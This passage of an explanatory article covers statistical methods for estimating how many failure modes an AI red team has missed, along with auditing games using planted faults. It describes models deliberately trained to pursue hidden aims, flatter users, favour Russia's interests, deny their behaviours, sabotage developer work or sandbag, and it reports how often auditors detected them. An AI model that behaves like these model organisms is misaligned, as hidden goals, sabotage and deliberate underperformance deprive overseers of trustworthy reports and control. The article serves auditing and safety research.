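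The bias shrank as the run went on. According to Böhme, this happens because a fuzzer of this kind makes fewer discoveries over time and so has less to adapt to. That explanation gives no reason to expect the bias to disappear when an attacker keeps training or a developer keeps repairing the target.

Some failures may also occur only under conditions that the search rarely meets. Böhme compares them to species that live only in Madagascar, which a survey of other rain forests would never find. If the refund assistant follows different rules for business accounts and no tester has opened one, the counts will not show that anything is missing.

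A team could avoid the adaptive bias by separating the search from the measurement. After searching however it likes, it could freeze its attacker, run a large batch of new sessions with nothing carried over between them, and calculate the estimates from that batch alone. The estimates would still apply only to failures the frozen attacker can find.

### What ordinary users would meet

A shop deciding whether to launch its assistant may care less about how many failure modes remain than about how many customers will encounter one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same fraction, f₁/n, for this question, but takes its sample from people using the software in a trial, not from a fuzzer. A defect that many users encounter will appear often in the sample, so the result reflects how people use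 the product.

The estimate depends heavily on whether n counts failures or customers. Suppose 10,000 customers try the assistant, 200 of them meet a failure, and 12 failure modes appear only once. Then about 12/200, or 6%, of further failures would be of a kind new to the shop, but only about 12/10,000, or 0.12%, of further customers would meet one.

The paper calls the fraction an upper bound because it is never too low on average, but it can easily be too low in a single sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the fraction averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the fraction was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%. A shop that wants an estimate that is rarely too low would have to add a safety margin to the fraction.

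Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on invented data, because public bug lists usually record each defect once, no matter how many people ran into it. The estimate also applies only to the software as it was during the trial. If the shop fixes one failure, customers may reach parts of the system that the failure had been blocking, so the counting has to start again.

The larger problem for a red team is that a failure that one ordinary customer in 100,000 would meet by accident may be the one that a fraudster looks for, uses every day and shares with others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which uses much smaller tests to predict how often rare behaviours will appear at large scale, acknowledges a similar limit, since adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

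### Very small samples

Many red teams find far fewer than 200 failures. With only ten, the basic estimate can be unusable. It gives a missing mass of 100% if all ten are of different kinds, and 0% if each kind appears at least twice.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) presents an alternative for samples of about this size. The method starts with a guess at the missing mass and reduces the observed frequencies to make room for it. It then calculates how much missing mass a sample of that size should have under the adjusted frequencies, and searches for a guess that equals the calculated amount. The method is mainly meant to estimate Shannon entropy. In simulations with ten samples from each of 72 distributions, it generally had lower errors than older methods when there were more kinds than samples.

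McCabe and Huang also cite limits that apply whatever formula is used. For the basic estimate, the average squared error in the worst case is at least about 0.6/n, where n is the number of failures sampled. That means a typical error of roughly 25 percentage points with ten failures and 5.5 points with 200. Counting the unseen kinds is harder. By the rule they use, ten samples are too few for a dependable count if there are more than about 35 kinds.

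*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) applies several estimates to 15 answers that a language model gave to the same question. Chao's formula predicted too many new answers, but it estimates all the answers that remain unseen, and the test counted only new answers in a further sample of limited size. A red team could make the same mistake by treating the estimated number of unseen modes as the number it will find next week.

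### Have red teams used these estimates?

Nobody appears to have published a missing-mass, unseen-mode or overlap estimate for the failure modes that an AI red team found, though several studies come close.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems language models know. They asked each model for theorem names thousands of times, checked the answers against reference works, and used a refined version of Good and Turing's method to estimate how many more it could name. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). A red team could apply the same method to failures, though it would have no reference work to check them against.

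*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses related methods to estimate how often a machine-learning system will face situations that were too rare in its data for reliable predictions. This measures gaps in the data, not confirmed failures. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studies attacks on AI agents and estimates how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of strategies tried. Its testing stops at the first success in each scenario, so it can't show how many kinds of failure are left.

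Researchers seldom publish the counts needed for this estimate. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that published lists of language-model errors give the final number of categories but not how that number grew as researchers collected more errors. It proposes drawing many smaller samples from the same set of failures and plotting how many categories each contains. A red team with a complete log could do this in minutes. If the curve is still rising steeply at the full sample, the team should expect to find more categories.

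### Planting faults and counting how many the team finds

A team can avoid relying on its own counts if someone hides known faults in a copy of the target. Suppose the shop's engineers plant 20 faults, and the testers, who don't know what they are, find 15 of them and 30 natural faults. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 75% of both. The assistant then has about 40 natural faults (30/0.75), and the testers have missed about ten of them.

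This method can reveal a gap that repeat counts would not show. If five of the planted faults leak private data and the testers find none, they know their search misses such failures.

AI researchers usually plant a fault by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, and they call the result a model organism. In 2025, Anthropic's *auditing hidden objectives* described a blind game in which four teams investigated a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three of the teams found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

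Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger, repeatable test with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, into a Llama model. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The scoring was generous, because the agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

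With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it a tool that makes the target continue raw text did not help. But when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for that tool, ran them all and gave the agent the results, success rose to 58.0%. The same change raised success with two other tools to 53.2% and 51.6%. This resembles a two-phase design, since the whole batch of prompts is written before the agent sees any replies. However, the gain may come from running more prompts, because in two-thirds of runs, agents that had to write their own prompts never used the text tool.

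The averages also hide differences between behaviours. Agents that could read summaries of Petri's conversations scored 30.9% overall, slightly worse than agents with chat alone. But when the model gave in to mistaken users, the agents with summaries identified it in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. When the model withheld information to protect animals, they identified it in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. A team that planted only one kind of fault could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which tool to use.

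A smaller game tested people and software together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced at most about 2,100 conversations per model from about 700 starting situations. A researcher then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

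The automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had found and flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but the system obscured them at the judging stage by combining them with thousands of others. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

Catching three out of three is also weak evidence of how often the method works. A method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether a team could spot models that deliberately underperform, states that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

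### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The calculation with 20 planted faults works only if those faults are as hard to find as natural ones. In *AuditBench*, averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models from the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on those from the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. A red team that had found 30 natural failure modes would estimate a total of 58 using the first rate and 135 using the second.

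In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often, then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity. Their success varied widely between training methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. Most earlier tests had added quirks afterwards, so those tests may have been too easy. The result may not apply to red teams that only talk to a model, since the researchers relied on internal activity.

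Planted faults can also be easy to notice in conversation. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that had learned false facts from artificial documents. Asking these models whether they held any surprising beliefs often exposed the false fact, because the documents had presented it as surprising. Arcadia Alignment's *your model organisms might be fried* reports that one set of *AuditBench* models mentioned fictional names from their training data in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. In a sample of those responses, 41% had nothing to do with the question. One reply objects that the main *AuditBench* results used other models. Another calls much of the evidence of damage weak but agrees that the planted behaviours are too conspicuous for a good test of auditing.

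Some researchers want planted faults to be harder than real ones. *three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which researchers design to be as difficult as possible, from natural ones, which show how a fault could arise in realistic training. A method that catches a worst-case fault should also catch easier ones. But estimating how many faults remain requires a typical sample of a model's faults, and neither kind is meant to provide one.

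Most of these experiments plant one fault in each model, but a real assistant may have dozens, so the detection rates they report could be far too optimistic. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in C code. One model found 91% of the flaws when each file had one and 39% when each file had nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few.

Some evidence suggests that the same tools find natural faults. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that Anthropic had tested on planted faults also found a behaviour that nobody had planted: two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, often drifted into expressions of spiritual bliss. This finding does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other natural faults the model had.

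The refund team could plant more realistic faults without training a model. An engineer could delete the rule about original payment methods from the assistant's instructions, or switch off the check on who placed an order. A shop might make these mistakes itself, though they are a poor guide to weaknesses that come from the model. The team would also need to plant many of them. If it planted ten and found seven, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the 30 natural failure modes it found could be out of a total of anywhere from 32 to 86.
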